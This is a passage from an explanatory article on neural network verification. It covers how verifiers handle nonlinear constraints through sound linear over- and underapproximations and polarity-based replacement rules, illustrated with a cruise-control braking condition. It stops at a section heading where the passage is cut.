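# Sound over- and underapproximation of nonlinear constraints in neural network verification

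## Verification queries and why nonlinear constraints are a problem for them

Neural network verification mathematically proves that a trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in a given set. Testing covers only finitely many inputs, so a network that passes a million tests may still break the rule on the next one. A verifier is a program that reasons about the whole set at once. ACAS Xu, a widely used set of test problems, consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons. Even for networks this small, the original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

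The properties that engineers most want to prove often come from physics and involve squares, products and sines. Verifiers were developed mainly for linear constraints, so much of the work on nonlinear properties consists of converting them into a form these tools can handle while keeping the proof valid.

### Networks as piecewise linear functions

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b and applies an activation function f, so the next layer receives f(Wx + b). Training fixes W and b. Verification research has concentrated on one activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

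A ReLU is linear on either side of zero. A network of ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear, which means that its input space falls into finitely many flat-sided regions, with a single linear function (plus a constant) in force on each. Take a network with one input and two neurons:

y = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1)

For x below 0, the output y is 0. Between 0 and 1 it is x, and above 1 it is 2 − x. To find out whether y can exceed 0.9, a verifier can solve an easy linear problem on each of the three pieces. The middle piece shows that it can, since x = 0.95 gives y = 0.95.

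The difficulty is the number of pieces. Every neuron is either on or off, so 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these patterns correspond to no input, but a verifier still has to rule them out, and much of the skill in designing one is finding ways to rule out huge numbers of them at once.

### From a property to a query

A property has the form "for every input in this set, the output satisfies this condition". Verifiers work on its negation, expressed as a query, which is a formula over the network's inputs and outputs that describes a violation. The verifier searches for values that make the formula true. For an image classifier, the input part of the query might require every pixel to be within a small distance of its value in a given photograph, and the output part might require some wrong class to score at least as high as the right one.

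If no input satisfies the query, it is unsatisfiable, and the property is proved. If some input does, the query is satisfiable, and that input is a counterexample. These terms confuse newcomers because "satisfiable" means that the property fails. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, follows the same convention. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) states that the competition's specifications define counterexamples, so a tool proves a property by showing that the specification has no solution.

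The smallest part of a query is an atom, which is a single comparison, such as y ≥ 0.9, with no "and", "or" or "not" in it. Queries usually also restrict each variable to an interval. Together these intervals form a box called the range, which matters because a linear approximation of a curved function is only valid on a bounded range.

*Verifying a specification*, part of the documentation for Vehicle, a language for writing such properties, describes verifiers as SMT solvers for a special domain. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be satisfied. In principle, one can write a network as a long list of equations, one per neuron, and give the list to a general SMT solver. A dedicated verifier instead takes the network itself as input and uses its layered structure.

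A verifier is sound if it returns "safe" only when no real counterexample exists. It is complete if it always reaches a decision and returns "unsafe" only when a real counterexample exists. Many useful tools are sound but incomplete because they sometimes return "unknown". In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, describe it as sound and complete on ReLU networks, with the usual condition "given enough time". SobolBox, another entrant, samples the network at many points and searches near the extremes. Its developer calls its "unsatisfiable" answers high-confidence but unsound, since a counterexample may lie between the samples.

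The competition's scoring suggests that the field considers a wrong answer much worse than an inconclusive one. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer, such as a false "safe", incurs a 150-point penalty.

### What a standard verifier takes as input

In Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, there is an exact definition of the queries that off-the-shelf tools handle. Such a query is a conjunction of atoms about the inputs, joined by "and" to a disjunction of cases, where each case is itself a conjunction of atoms about the outputs, or about inputs and outputs together:

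(input atoms) and (case 1 or case 2 or …)

All the atoms must be linear. The authors call a query of this shape "normalized".

Restricting queries to linear atoms lets the verifier use linear programming, which is mature and fast. On one piece of a ReLU network, the outputs are linear functions of the inputs, so a conjunction of linear atoms defines a polyhedron, and a linear program can determine whether it is empty. The verifier handles disjunctions by checking each case separately. A nonlinear atom gives the region a curved boundary, which a linear program cannot represent.

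The logical structure is a lesser obstacle, though it can still require a lot of computation. Any formula can be rewritten as a disjunction of conjunctions, but joining n choices of the form "a or b" with "and" produces 2ⁿ cases. According to Vehicle's documentation, some tools don't support "or", so one readable property becomes many separate queries.

### Where the nonlinear atoms come from

Linear properties may not be enough for a network that controls a machine, because the proof has to help show that the machine is safe. Checking the network's inputs and outputs in isolation cannot establish that a car is safe, because safety depends on what the car does after each decision. Some tools analyse the network and the car together over a limited period, but their guarantees tend to cover only seconds, and a cruise control has to be safe however long the trip lasts.

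Teuber and colleagues obtain a guarantee with no time limit. They start from a control envelope, a loose description of many permissible strategies, which somebody has already proved safe for all time in a logic designed for physical systems. They use that proof to derive a formula that determines which accelerations are permissible in each state of the car. They then verify that the network always picks a permissible acceleration. The property to be verified now includes the car's physics, and since motion under constant acceleration is quadratic in time, it contains polynomials. It can also have any logical structure. Teuber and colleagues call verification against nonlinear specifications a "notoriously neglected topic".

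Their running example is adaptive cruise control, and a simplified version of it will serve for hand calculation throughout. A car approaches another car that drives ahead at constant speed. Let p be the distance between them, v the closing speed and B the strongest braking available. At full braking the closing speed falls to zero after a time v/B, and during that time the gap shrinks by v²/(2B). A crash can still be avoided if

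p ≥ v²/(2B)

With B = 100 this becomes p ≥ v²/200. In metres and seconds that would be extremely strong braking, but it keeps the arithmetic easy. A closing speed of 20 needs a distance of 2, a speed of 60 needs 18, and a speed of 100 needs 50. If p is exactly v²/200, the cars touch just as the closing speed reaches zero, and the example counts this as avoiding a collision.

The range for v is [0, 100]. Teuber and colleagues instead use a signed relative velocity, the rate at which the gap changes, which is negative when a car is approaching. Here, v is that velocity with the sign flipped. Squaring removes the sign, but a car that is falling behind needs no braking distance, however large v² is. Requiring v ≥ 0 excludes that case.

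Now let a network read p and v and choose an acceleration a, negative for braking, which the car holds for a short period T. Afterwards the closing speed is v + aT and the gap is p − vT − aT²/2. Provided the closing speed does not drop below zero in the meantime, a violation is a state in which the crash was avoidable before the decision and is unavoidable after it:

p ≥ v²/200 and p − vT − aT²/2 < (v + aT)²/200

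Suppose p = 50, v = 100 and T = 0.1. If the network brakes fully, with a = −100, the closing speed drops to 90 and the gap to 40.5. The distance needed at speed 90 is 8100/200 = 40.5, so the car stays exactly on the safe boundary. If the network returns a = 0, the gap shrinks to 40 while the car still needs 50, so the point (50, 100) is a counterexample. Multiplying out the right-hand side of the second atom gives terms in v², a² and va. The va term is the product of an input and an output, which is harder to enclose than a square.

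Other systems involve other nonlinear functions. Besides cruise control, Teuber and colleagues study airborne collision avoidance and steering. The ml4acopf benchmark for electricity grids tests whether a neural network's proposed settings satisfy the equations of alternating current, which contain squares, sines and cosines.

### Solvers that handle curves exactly

Formulas with polynomial constraints over the real numbers are decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always settle them, and Teuber and colleagues note that this extends to the safety of ReLU networks. Several general SMT solvers implement such algorithms. But the running time of the classical exact method grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case, and a network has a variable for every neuron and an on/off choice for every ReLU, so these solvers scale badly to networks.

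Linear verifiers, by contrast, have become very strong. α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won the main track of the 2026 competition, settling 3,164 of 3,373 instances. It makes sense to look for a way to use such tools on nonlinear queries.

### What the query format and the tools accept today

Verifiers share a common query language, VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 was so restrictive in practice that benchmark designers moved parts of the property into the network. For the ml4acopf benchmark, Ladner and colleagues report, the designers appended layers that compute the grid equations, including sines, because the format had no trigonometric functions. The query then only has to compare an output with a threshold. Another team wanted to compare a network's output with a linear function of its input, and had to add a connection that copies the inputs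 to the output side. Such workarounds satisfy the format but leave the mathematics as hard as before, because the verifier still has to handle the nonlinear functions, now as layers of the network.

Version 2.0 removes part of the restriction. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced it in December 2025, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the grammar. The grammar has "and", "or", six comparisons, addition, subtraction and multiplication, which are enough to write any polynomial. It has no division, but the braking condition can be written as v² ≤ 200p, which is roughly `(<= (* V V) (* 200.0 P))` in the format's prefix notation. It also has no sine, so the grid equations would still have to be part of the network. Because it has no "not", whoever writes the query must move every negation into the comparisons, for example by changing "not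 p ≥ v²/200" to p < v²/200.

Whether multiplication is new in version 2.0 is a little unclear. Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 offers the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0, yet they also list nonlinear arithmetic among the new features that developers may take their time to support. The discrepancy probably arises because version 1.0 never had a formal grammar, so what counted as legal depended on what each tool could read.

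A tool can conform to the new standard without supporting nonlinear queries. The standard defines named subsets of the language, called logics, and a command for reporting which features a verifier supports. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database*, a software package, collects these reports, and users can search it for verifiers that support polynomial arithmetic.

The 2026 competition gives some evidence about which verifiers actually support nonlinear queries. Its secondary "extended" track includes a benchmark called `adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026`, which has one network and 50 instances. The benchmark exists only in the new format, so a tool could not fall back on version 1.0. The organisers had not yet received a description of it when they published their report, so the name is the main clue to its content. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, and the others get a proportion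 of that. Ladner and colleagues give α,β-CROWN a total of 600 over the track's six benchmarks, so it must have come first or joint first on the cruise-control problems too. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant, has 574, so it must have scored at least 74 on every benchmark. At least two verifiers therefore now take these queries directly. Since the points are relative, they don't show how many of the 50 instances even the winner solved.

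The 2024 statement by Teuber and colleagues that off-the-shelf tools support only linear constraints is therefore out of date for the leading tools, although it probably still holds for many others. However, parsing a nonlinear atom is easier than verifying a query that contains one. α,β-CROWN uses linear bound propagation, which encloses each nonlinear function between two linear ones and carries those bounds through the calculation. Verifiers of this kind therefore replace the square in p ≥ v²/200 with a linear approximation, whether it appears in the query or in an extra layer of the network. A linear approximation of this constraint either admits some points that the original excludes or excludes some that it admits.

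## What it means to over- or underapproximate a constraint

An overapproximation of a constraint can err only by admitting too many points, and an underapproximation only by admitting too few. A line drawn through the middle of a curve admits points that aren't on the curve and excludes points that are, so a verifier can't base a proof on it.

### Definitions

Teuber and colleagues define both notions relative to a range R. Take an atom a. A constraint a⁺ overapproximates a if every point of R that satisfies a also satisfies a⁺. A constraint a⁻ underapproximates a if every point of R that satisfies a⁻ also satisfies a. As sets of solutions within R:

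solutions of a⁻ ⊆ solutions of a ⊆ solutions of a⁺

The inclusions need to hold only within R. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) write them as implications: a⁻ implies a, and a implies a⁺. An underapproximation is therefore a sufficient condition for the atom, and an overapproximation is a necessary one. In *Convex Restriction of Power Flow Feasible Sets*, Lee, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) use the corresponding terms from optimisation: a restriction lies inside the feasible set, and a relaxation contains it.

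Neither definition requires an approximation to be useful. The constraint "true", which every point satisfies, overapproximates every atom, and "false" underapproximates every atom. *Overapproximation of Non-Linear Integer Arithmetic for Smart Contract Verification* (2024) defines one overapproximation as tighter than another if its solutions form a subset of the other's. For underapproximations the order is reversed, since a larger set is better. Many pairs cannot be compared this way because each approximation admits points that the other excludes, but they can be combined. Joining two overapproximations with "and" gives another overapproximation of the atom, and joining two underapproximations with "or" gives another underapproximation.

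The smart-contract paper uses a weaker definition of overapproximation for whole formulas. One formula overapproximates another if the other is unsatisfiable whenever the first is. This is enough when the new formula replaces the entire problem, but not when it replaces a single atom, because a query joins that atom to others. By the weaker definition, v = 7 would overapproximate p ≥ v²/200, because both have solutions. Suppose the query also contains v = 20 and p = 10. The original query has a solution, since a closing speed of 20 requires a distance of at least 2 and p is 10. But v = 7 contradicts v = 20, so a verifier that made the replacement would wrongly answer "safe". Requiring the replacement to keep every solution of the original atom prevents this error.

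### Bounds on a term and approximations of an atom

Authors apply the word "overapproximation" to both terms and atoms, which causes confusion. A term, such as p − v²/200, has a numerical value at each point, while an atom, such as p − v²/200 ≥ 0, is true or false. Terms have lower and upper bounds, and atoms have under- and overapproximations. Replacing a term in an atom with an upper bound doesn't always overapproximate the atom.

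Suppose L ≤ f ≤ U everywhere on the range. If f > 0 at some point, then U > 0 there, so U > 0 overapproximates f > 0. If L > 0 at some point, then f > 0 there, so L > 0 underapproximates f > 0. The bounds swap roles for f ≤ 0. Wherever f ≤ 0, we also have L ≤ 0, so L ≤ 0 is the overapproximation. Wherever U ≤ 0, we also have f ≤ 0, so U ≤ 0 is the underapproximation.

| Atom | Overapproximation | Underapproximation |
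|---|---|---|
| f > 0 | U > 0 | L > 0 |
| f ≥ 0 | U ≥ 0 | L ≥ 0 |
| f < 0 | L < 0 | U < 0 |
| f ≤ 0 | L ≤ 0 | U ≤ 0 |

Two papers can therefore both be right but appear to contradict each other because their constraints are written in different directions. Lee and colleagues write h ≤ 0 and obtain the inner set from the upper bound, while Zhang and colleagues write g ≥ 0 and obtain it from the lower bound.

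Negation also swaps over- and underapproximation. The negation of f > 0 is f ≤ 0, and the table shows that negating the overapproximation U > 0 gives U ≤ 0, which underapproximates f ≤ 0. This holds for any atom, because if a implies a⁺, then "not a⁺" implies "not a". Which approximation a verifier needs for an atom therefore depends on the atom's polarity, meaning whether the number of negations above it is even or odd.

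A valid bound stays valid when it is loosened, because if L lies below f, any function below L also lies below f. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) rely on this in *Closing the Loop*, where they first enclose a function between piecewise linear surfaces and then enclose those surfaces between a single pair of linear functions. The linear functions are simpler and usually looser than the surfaces, but they still enclose the original function, so every row of the table applies to them.

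### The braking condition between two lines

The running example is the atom p ≥ v²/200 for closing speeds v in [0, 100]. On this range the curve v²/200 rises from 0 to 50. The chord, which is the straight line through the curve's two endpoints, is v/2. It never lies below the curve, because

v/2 − v²/200 = v(100 − v)/200

and the right-hand side is at least 0 for every v from 0 to 100. A distance of at least v/2 is therefore always enough, and p ≥ v/2 underapproximates the atom.

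For the other side, take the tangent at v = 50. The curve has height 12.5 and slope 1/2 there, so the tangent is v/2 − 12.5. It never lies above the curve, because

v²/200 − (v/2 − 12.5) = (v − 50)²/200

and a square is never negative. Hence p ≥ v/2 − 12.5 overapproximates the atom. On the range, the three constraints form a chain:

p ≥ v/2 implies p ≥ v²/200, which implies p ≥ v/2 − 12.5

The upper bound on v²/200 gives the underapproximation. This agrees with the table when the atom is written as f ≥ 0 with f = p − v²/200. Since f subtracts v²/200, an upper bound on that term gives a lower bound on f.

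Teuber and colleagues give a different underapproximation for the same atom, with two steps in place of a line. With B = 100 it reads:

(v > 50 and p ≥ 50) or (v ≤ 50 and p ≥ 12.5)

Since v² grows with v on this range, the distance needed on each half is largest at the highest speed in that half. It is 12.5 at a speed of 50 and 50 at a speed of 100. Requiring that largest distance on the whole half is therefore safe. The table below compares the distance each constraint requires.

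| Closing speed v | Atom | Tangent (over) | Chord (under) | Two steps (under) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | −2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 8 | 7.5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 18 | 17.5 | 30 | 50 |
| 100 | 50 | 37.5 | 50 | 50 |

A car at distance 20 with a closing speed of 60 can still stop in time, since it needs a distance of only 18, yet both underapproximations exclude this state. At distance 0 and closing speed 20, the cars are already touching. The atom excludes this state, but the tangent version admits it because it requires a distance of only −2.5.

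Neither the chord version nor the two-step version contains the other. At a speed of 40, a distance of 15 satisfies the steps but not the chord, while at 60, a distance of 35 satisfies the chord but not the steps. The approximations can still be ranked roughly by area. If p runs from 0 to 100, as in the experiments by Teuber and colleagues, the atom holds on about 8,333 of the 10,000 square units. The chord version leaves out 10% of that region and the two-step version 17.5%, while the tangent version adds about 3% to it. The steps also introduce an "or", which gives the verifier more cases to check. Their main advantage here is that they are easy to understand.

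The chord also shows why the definition needs the range. At a closing speed of 120 the car needs a distance of 72, but the chord requires only 60, so p ≥ v/2 no longer underapproximates the constraint. It also fails for negative v, where v/2 is negative but the square is positive. Teuber and colleagues note that their two-step formula also needs a more complex replacement when the relative velocity can be positive or negative. The tangent stays below the curve for every v, because the proof that it does so doesn't use the range.

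When Teuber and colleagues linearise a query, they keep the nonlinear atom a and add the implications from a⁻ to a and from a to a⁺. Both implications are true everywhere on the range, so the enlarged query has the same solutions as the original. They approximate only when they pass the linear part to a standard verifier and leave out the nonlinear atoms.

### Equations

An equation y = f(x) is two inequalities at once, y ≤ f(x) and y ≥ f(x). To overapproximate it, a verifier has to overapproximate both, which takes a bound on each side:

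L(x) ≤ y ≤ U(x)

Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) treat the motion of a controlled system this way in *OVERT*. OVERT is an algorithm that breaks a complicated formula into small equations such as y = sin(x), then replaces each nonlinear one with piecewise linear upper and lower bounds, which form a band containing the curve. For y = v²/200, the band is v/2 − 12.5 ≤ y ≤ v/2, which has a constant height of 12.5.

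Underapproximating an equation is much harder. The equation y = f(x) combines y ≥ f(x) and y ≤ f(x), which the table replaces with y ≥ U(x) and y ≤ L(x). Since L ≤ U, both can hold only where the two bounds meet. The chord and the tangent at 50 are parallel and never meet, so the underapproximation is empty.

Choosing better lines would barely improve the underapproximation. A conjunction of linear atoms describes a convex set, which contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A segment between two points of a parabola leaves the parabola immediately, so a convex set inside the parabola has at most one point. Allowing "or" gives at most one point per case. Lee and colleagues observe that a single point is the only possible convex inner approximation of a general nonlinear surface defined by equations. Some surfaces do contain larger convex sets. The graph of a ReLU consists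 of two straight pieces, and the graph of z = xy contains straight lines, such as z = 2x where y = 2, though each line covers no area of the surface.

The way a query is written therefore matters. The braking condition can also be written as "y = v²/200 and p ≥ y", with y as a helper variable. Underapproximating the two atoms separately fails, because the equation has no useful linear underapproximation. Eliminating y first gives p ≥ v²/200, and the underapproximation p ≥ v/2 keeps many of its solutions. OVERT introduces such helper variables, and Teuber and colleagues eliminate them before approximating.

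Lee and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this idea for electricity grids, where elimination by hand is impossible. An operator chooses how much power the generators feed in, and the voltages and phase angles then follow from nonlinear equations. Lee and colleagues look for settings that have at least one acceptable solution, rather than approximating the set of all pairs of settings and voltages. The set of such settings usually has an interior, so a convex set can fit inside it. To show that a setting belongs to this set, they rewrite the equations as x = F(x), where x stands for the unknown voltages and angles, and search for a polytope that F maps into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a solution inside the polytope. If every point of the polytope respects the grid's operating limits, so does the solution, which doesn't need to be computed.

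The opposite is true of a negated equation. The constraint y ≠ f(x) has a large underapproximation, "y > U(x) or y < L(x)", but any overapproximation must include nearly every point.

### Sets of reachable states and sets of inputs

In control theory, "overapproximation" often refers to a set of states. The reachable set contains every state that a system can be in after a given number of steps, and an overapproximation is any set that contains it. One way to get such a set is to overapproximate the equations of motion. Suppose a model computes the stopping distance y = v²/200 for closing speeds between 40 and 60, so the true values run from 8 to 18. Replacing the equation with the band lets y lie anywhere from 7.5 to 30, which includes all the true values. For whole systems, Akinwande and colleagues prove in *Closing the Loop* that propagating valid bounds on every nonlinear part of the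 dynamics and the network yields an overapproximation of the reachable states at each time step.

Computing backwards from a target requires more care when disturbances can give one state several successors. For such systems, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that must reach the target from states that may reach it. To prove that a system always reaches its goal, one can underapproximate the states that must get there and check that the result contains every starting state. To prove that it never enters a dangerous region, one can overapproximate the states that may get there and check that the result contains no starting state. The difference between "must" and "may" is a property of the system and disappears without disturbances. The computation still has an error, which "under" and "over" describe.

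PREMAP, the framework of Zhang and colleagues, approximates a preimage, the set of inputs in a given box for which a network's output satisfies a condition. Here the condition is linear and the network is nonlinear. In their example, a small network assigns a point (x₁, x₂) in a 2 × 2 square to one of four parking lots, one in each quarter. The condition that lot 1 scores at least as high as lot 2 can be written g ≥ 0, where g is lot 1's score minus lot 2's. A linear lower bound on g therefore gives an underapproximation, and a linear upper bound gives an overapproximation. At x₂ = 0.5, the underapproximation allows x₁ up to about 0.84 and the overapproximation up to about 1.20, so the network's own dividing line must lie between these values.

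Every input in an underapproximation of a preimage satisfies the condition, which is why Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, consider it a stronger guarantee than an overapproximation. Its volume gives a lower limit on the share of inputs that satisfy the condition, which is enough to prove a statement such as "at least 90% of inputs satisfy the condition". An overapproximation can't prove this, because some of its volume may consist of inputs that violate the condition. However, an underapproximation may contain very few inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that it was often empty in the early rounds of their algorithm, before they had divided the input box into smaller parts.

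### Approximations that bound on neither side

A model fitted to data usually lies above the true function in some places and below it in others. The line v/2 − 6.25, halfway between the tangent and the chord, stays within 6.25 of v²/200 throughout the range, a smaller maximum error than either of them has. But at a speed of 50 it requires 18.75 where 12.5 is enough, and at 100 it requires only 43.75 where the car needs 50. Sidrane and colleagues point out that a proof about a fitted model does not carry over to the original system.

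A proven error bound fixes this. Adding 6.25 to the middle line gives the chord, and subtracting 6.25 gives the tangent. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) does the same with polynomials. If a polynomial differs from the true function by at most ε, the band of half-width ε around it contains the function's graph. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses an error bound for a neural network trained to approximate a value function, whose level sets describe the states a system can reach. If the reachable states are those with a value of at most 0, then a network value of at most −ε proves that a state is reachable, and a value above ε proves that it is not. The bound ε must hold at every point of the range, so the largest error found on a sample of points is not enough.

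## Why soundness needs both directions

Replacing a nonlinear atom with a linear one can add solutions to a query or remove them. Added solutions can make the verifier less precise, because they may be spurious counterexamples. If the replacement instead removes every real counterexample, the verifier is unsound, because it returns "safe" for a network that violates the specification. Whether a replacement adds or removes solutions depends on the approximation and on the number of negations above the atom.

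### Polarity

An atom has positive polarity where it stands under an even number of negations and negative polarity where the number is odd. Take the formula

p ≥ v²/200 and not (a > 0 or not p ≥ 50)

The first atom has no negation above it, so it is positive. The atom a > 0 has one negation above it, so it is negative. The atom p ≥ 50 has two, so it is positive.

"If A then B" means "not A or B", so it adds an implicit negation to everything in A. *Propositional Logic*, a chapter of lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, counts such negations when defining polarity. It gives polarity 0 to anything inside "A if and only if B", because that formula means "if A then B, and if B then A", where each side appears once positively and once negatively.

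Polarity belongs to an occurrence of an atom. Consider a rule that distinguishes two cases:

(p ≥ v²/200 and F) or (not p ≥ v²/200 and G)

Here F and G stand for any further conditions. The braking condition occurs positively in the first case and negatively in the second.

### The replacement rule

A verifier can safely weaken a query by replacing each positive occurrence of a nonlinear atom with an overapproximation and each negative occurrence with an underapproximation. Every solution of the original query is then also a solution of the new one. So if the new query is unsatisfiable, the original is too, which proves the property.

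The proof constructs two new versions of every formula F, called weak(F) and strong(F). For a nonlinear atom a, weak(a) is the overapproximation a⁺ and strong(a) is the underapproximation a⁻. Linear atoms stay as they are. "And" and "or" pass the construction on to their parts, so weak(F and G) is "weak(F) and weak(G)". Negation swaps the versions:

weak(not F) = not strong(F)
strong(not F) = not weak(F)

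At every point of the range, strong(F) implies F, and F implies weak(F). For atoms, this follows from the definition of the two approximations. If "F and G" holds at a point, then F and G both hold there, so weak(F) and weak(G) hold too. The same argument works for "or" and for the strong versions.

The remaining case is negation, which reverses implications, as it did for single atoms. Since strong(F) implies F, "not F" implies "not strong(F)", which is weak(not F). The other half, that strong(not F) implies "not F", follows in the same way because F implies weak(F). Every query is built in finitely many such steps, so the claim holds for the whole query.

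The rule follows because each negation above an atom switches between weak and strong. The top of the formula is weak, so an atom a under an even number of negations becomes a⁺, and one under an odd number becomes a⁻. *Propositional Logic* contains the same fact for one replacement at a time. Replacing a positive subformula with a true one, or a negative subformula with a false one, keeps a true formula true. The notes leave the proof as an exercise.

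The query has to keep the constraints that confine each variable to its range, since the approximations are only valid there. The network is also a positive constraint in the problem, linking inputs to outputs. A verifier may treat it exactly or overapproximate it, but underapproximating it would exclude real behaviour.

The count of negations can continue inside an atom. In *Special Relations in Automated Deduction*, Manna and Waldinger extend polarity from formulas to terms, relative to a relation such as ≥. In p ≥ v²/200, the comparison acts on the square like one negation, which is why the atom's overapproximation used a lower bound on the square. The "not" in "not p ≥ v²/200" adds a second negation, so overapproximating that formula requires an upper bound on the square.

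### Assumptions and requirements

Safety properties usually have the form "if the assumption holds, so does the requirement". A violation is a point where the assumption holds and the requirement fails, so the query is

assumption and not requirement

Teuber and colleagues' safety proof for cruise control uses the query "invariant and not monitor", whose two halves have opposite polarities. The invariant describes the states from which their control envelope is safe, and the monitor is the formula for permissible accelerations.

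In the simplified braking example, let p′ and v′ be the distance and closing speed after the network's decision has been in force for the period T. Since T is fixed, both are linear in p, v and a. The query becomes

p ≥ v²/200 and not (p′ ≥ v′²/200)

with v and v′ both between 0 and 100. It contains the same function twice, once in each polarity. The tangent v/2 − 12.5 gives the overapproximation and the chord v/2 the underapproximation.

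At a closing speed of 60, the requirement is p′ ≥ 18, its overapproximation is p′ ≥ 17.5, and its underapproximation is p′ ≥ 30. Negating the overapproximation gives p′ < 17.5, which excludes the real violation p′ = 17.8. Negating the underapproximation gives p′ < 30, which includes 17.8 but also 25, a distance at which the car can still stop.

At this speed the tangent is much more accurate than the chord, with an error of 0.5 compared to 12. But only the tangent breaks the proof, because its error is on the wrong side.

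The violation at 17.8 can actually occur. Suppose the car is 23.8 behind the other with a closing speed of 60, and the network chooses a = 0 for T = 0.1. The gap shrinks by 6 to 17.8, and the car can no longer stop in time. Full braking would have left a gap of 18.3 and a closing speed of 50, at which the car needs only 12.5 to stop. The table shows how each combination of approximations handles this violation.

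| Assumption at v = 60 | Negated requirement at v′ = 60 | Keeps the violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Over: p ≥ 17.5 | Under: p′ < 30 | Yes |
| Over: p ≥ 17.5 | Over: p′ < 17.5 | No |
| Under: p ≥ 30 | Under: p′ < 30 | No |
| Under: p ≥ 30 | Over: p′ < 17.5 | No |

Overapproximating everything, as in the second row, can make the verifier miss unsafe behavior. For example, a network might choose a = 0 at every distance from 23.5 to 35 when the closing speed is 60. The query in the second row has no solution for these states because the gap never falls below 17.5. The verifier therefore returns "safe", although every starting distance below 24 leads to a state from which a crash is unavoidable.

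Both bounds are still needed after the negations are moved into the comparisons, as version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format requires. The second half of the query becomes p′ < v′²/200, which is a positive atom, so under the rule it must now be overapproximated. By the table of bounds given earlier, the overapproximation is p′ < v′/2, or p′ < 30 at a speed of 60, which is the same constraint as before. The assumption therefore still needs a lower bound on its square, while the requirement needs an upper bound.

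*δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) uses a negation-free form to obtain guarantees for numerical solvers. It loosens every atom by a small positive number δ. In the version given in *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (2013), t ≥ 0 becomes t ≥ −δ and t > 0 becomes t > −δ, which overapproximates each atom. The formula stays nonlinear, but a solver with bounded numerical error can handle it. The solver returns either "unsat", which also holds for the original formula, or "δ-sat", which means only that the loosened formula has a solution. Allowing this weaker second answer makes the problem decidable on bounded ranges, even for formulas with sines, for which exact satisfiability is undecidable.

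Gao and colleagues argue that a "δ-sat" answer is useful in itself, because a system that a tiny disturbance would make unsafe can hardly count as safe in practice. This argument is persuasive when δ is a millimetre, but it doesn't apply to coarse linear bounds. The chord lies up to 12.5 above the curve, and a car with that much distance to spare is not close to a collision.

### Real counterexamples and "unknown"

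The proof above also yields a dual rule. Underapproximating the positive atoms and overapproximating the negative ones strengthens the query. Since strong(F) implies F, every solution of the strengthened query also solves the original, and it is a real counterexample provided it matches what the network computes. If the verifier has overapproximated the network, it must run the network on the input it found to check this.

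For the braking query, the strengthened version is

p ≥ v/2 and not (p′ ≥ v′/2 − 12.5)

Suppose the network accelerates at 100 from a distance of 45 and a closing speed of 90. The assumption p ≥ 45 holds. After 0.1 the speed is 100 and the gap is 45 − 9 − 0.5 = 35.5, which is below the 37.5 that the tangent requires. This establishes a real violation without a further check of the squares. The car would need a distance of 50, well above the 35.5 it has.

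If the strengthened query has no solution, the original may or may not have one. The violation at 17.8 is in the last row of the table, where both halves exclude it. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (2018) defines a corresponding δ-weakening and δ-strengthening of a formula for numerical solvers.

A verifier that uses only these approximations can return "safe" if the weakened query has no solution and "unsafe" if the strengthened query has one. These two cases cannot both occur, because any solution of the strengthened query also solves the weakened one. If the weakened query has a solution but the strengthened one does not, the verifier must return "unknown".

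The result can be "unknown" whether the network is safe or unsafe. The network that chooses a = 0 at distances from 23.5 to 35 and a closing speed of 60 makes some unsafe decisions. The gap ends up between 17.5 and 29, so the weakened query has solutions. The strengthened query has none, because it only covers starting distances of 30 or more, from which the gap stays at 24 or above. If the network instead brakes fully below a distance of 25 and is otherwise the same, all its decisions in these states are safe, but the weakened query still has solutions and the strengthened query still has none.

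In *Fit-LRP*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) work with a requirement of the form f(x) < 0 on a region R, where f may contain a neural network. The query is "x is in R and not f(x) < 0". Under the rule, a verifier may enlarge R to a simpler region and replace f with an upper bound U. If the maximum of U over the larger region is negative, this proves the property. If it isn't, the bound may be too loose.

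One example from Yarbrough and colleagues is a spacecraft's speed limit during docking, where R has an octagonal outline. Maximising a linear upper bound U on f over the smallest box around R gives 23.1, at a corner outside the octagon. This result is sound but inconclusive. Maximising U over R itself gives −0.82, which proves the requirement. When the maximum is not negative, their algorithm evaluates f at the point where U is largest. If f is negative there, the algorithm divides the box and tries again, and it returns "Unknown" if it reaches its limit on the number of boxes.

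### When one direction is enough

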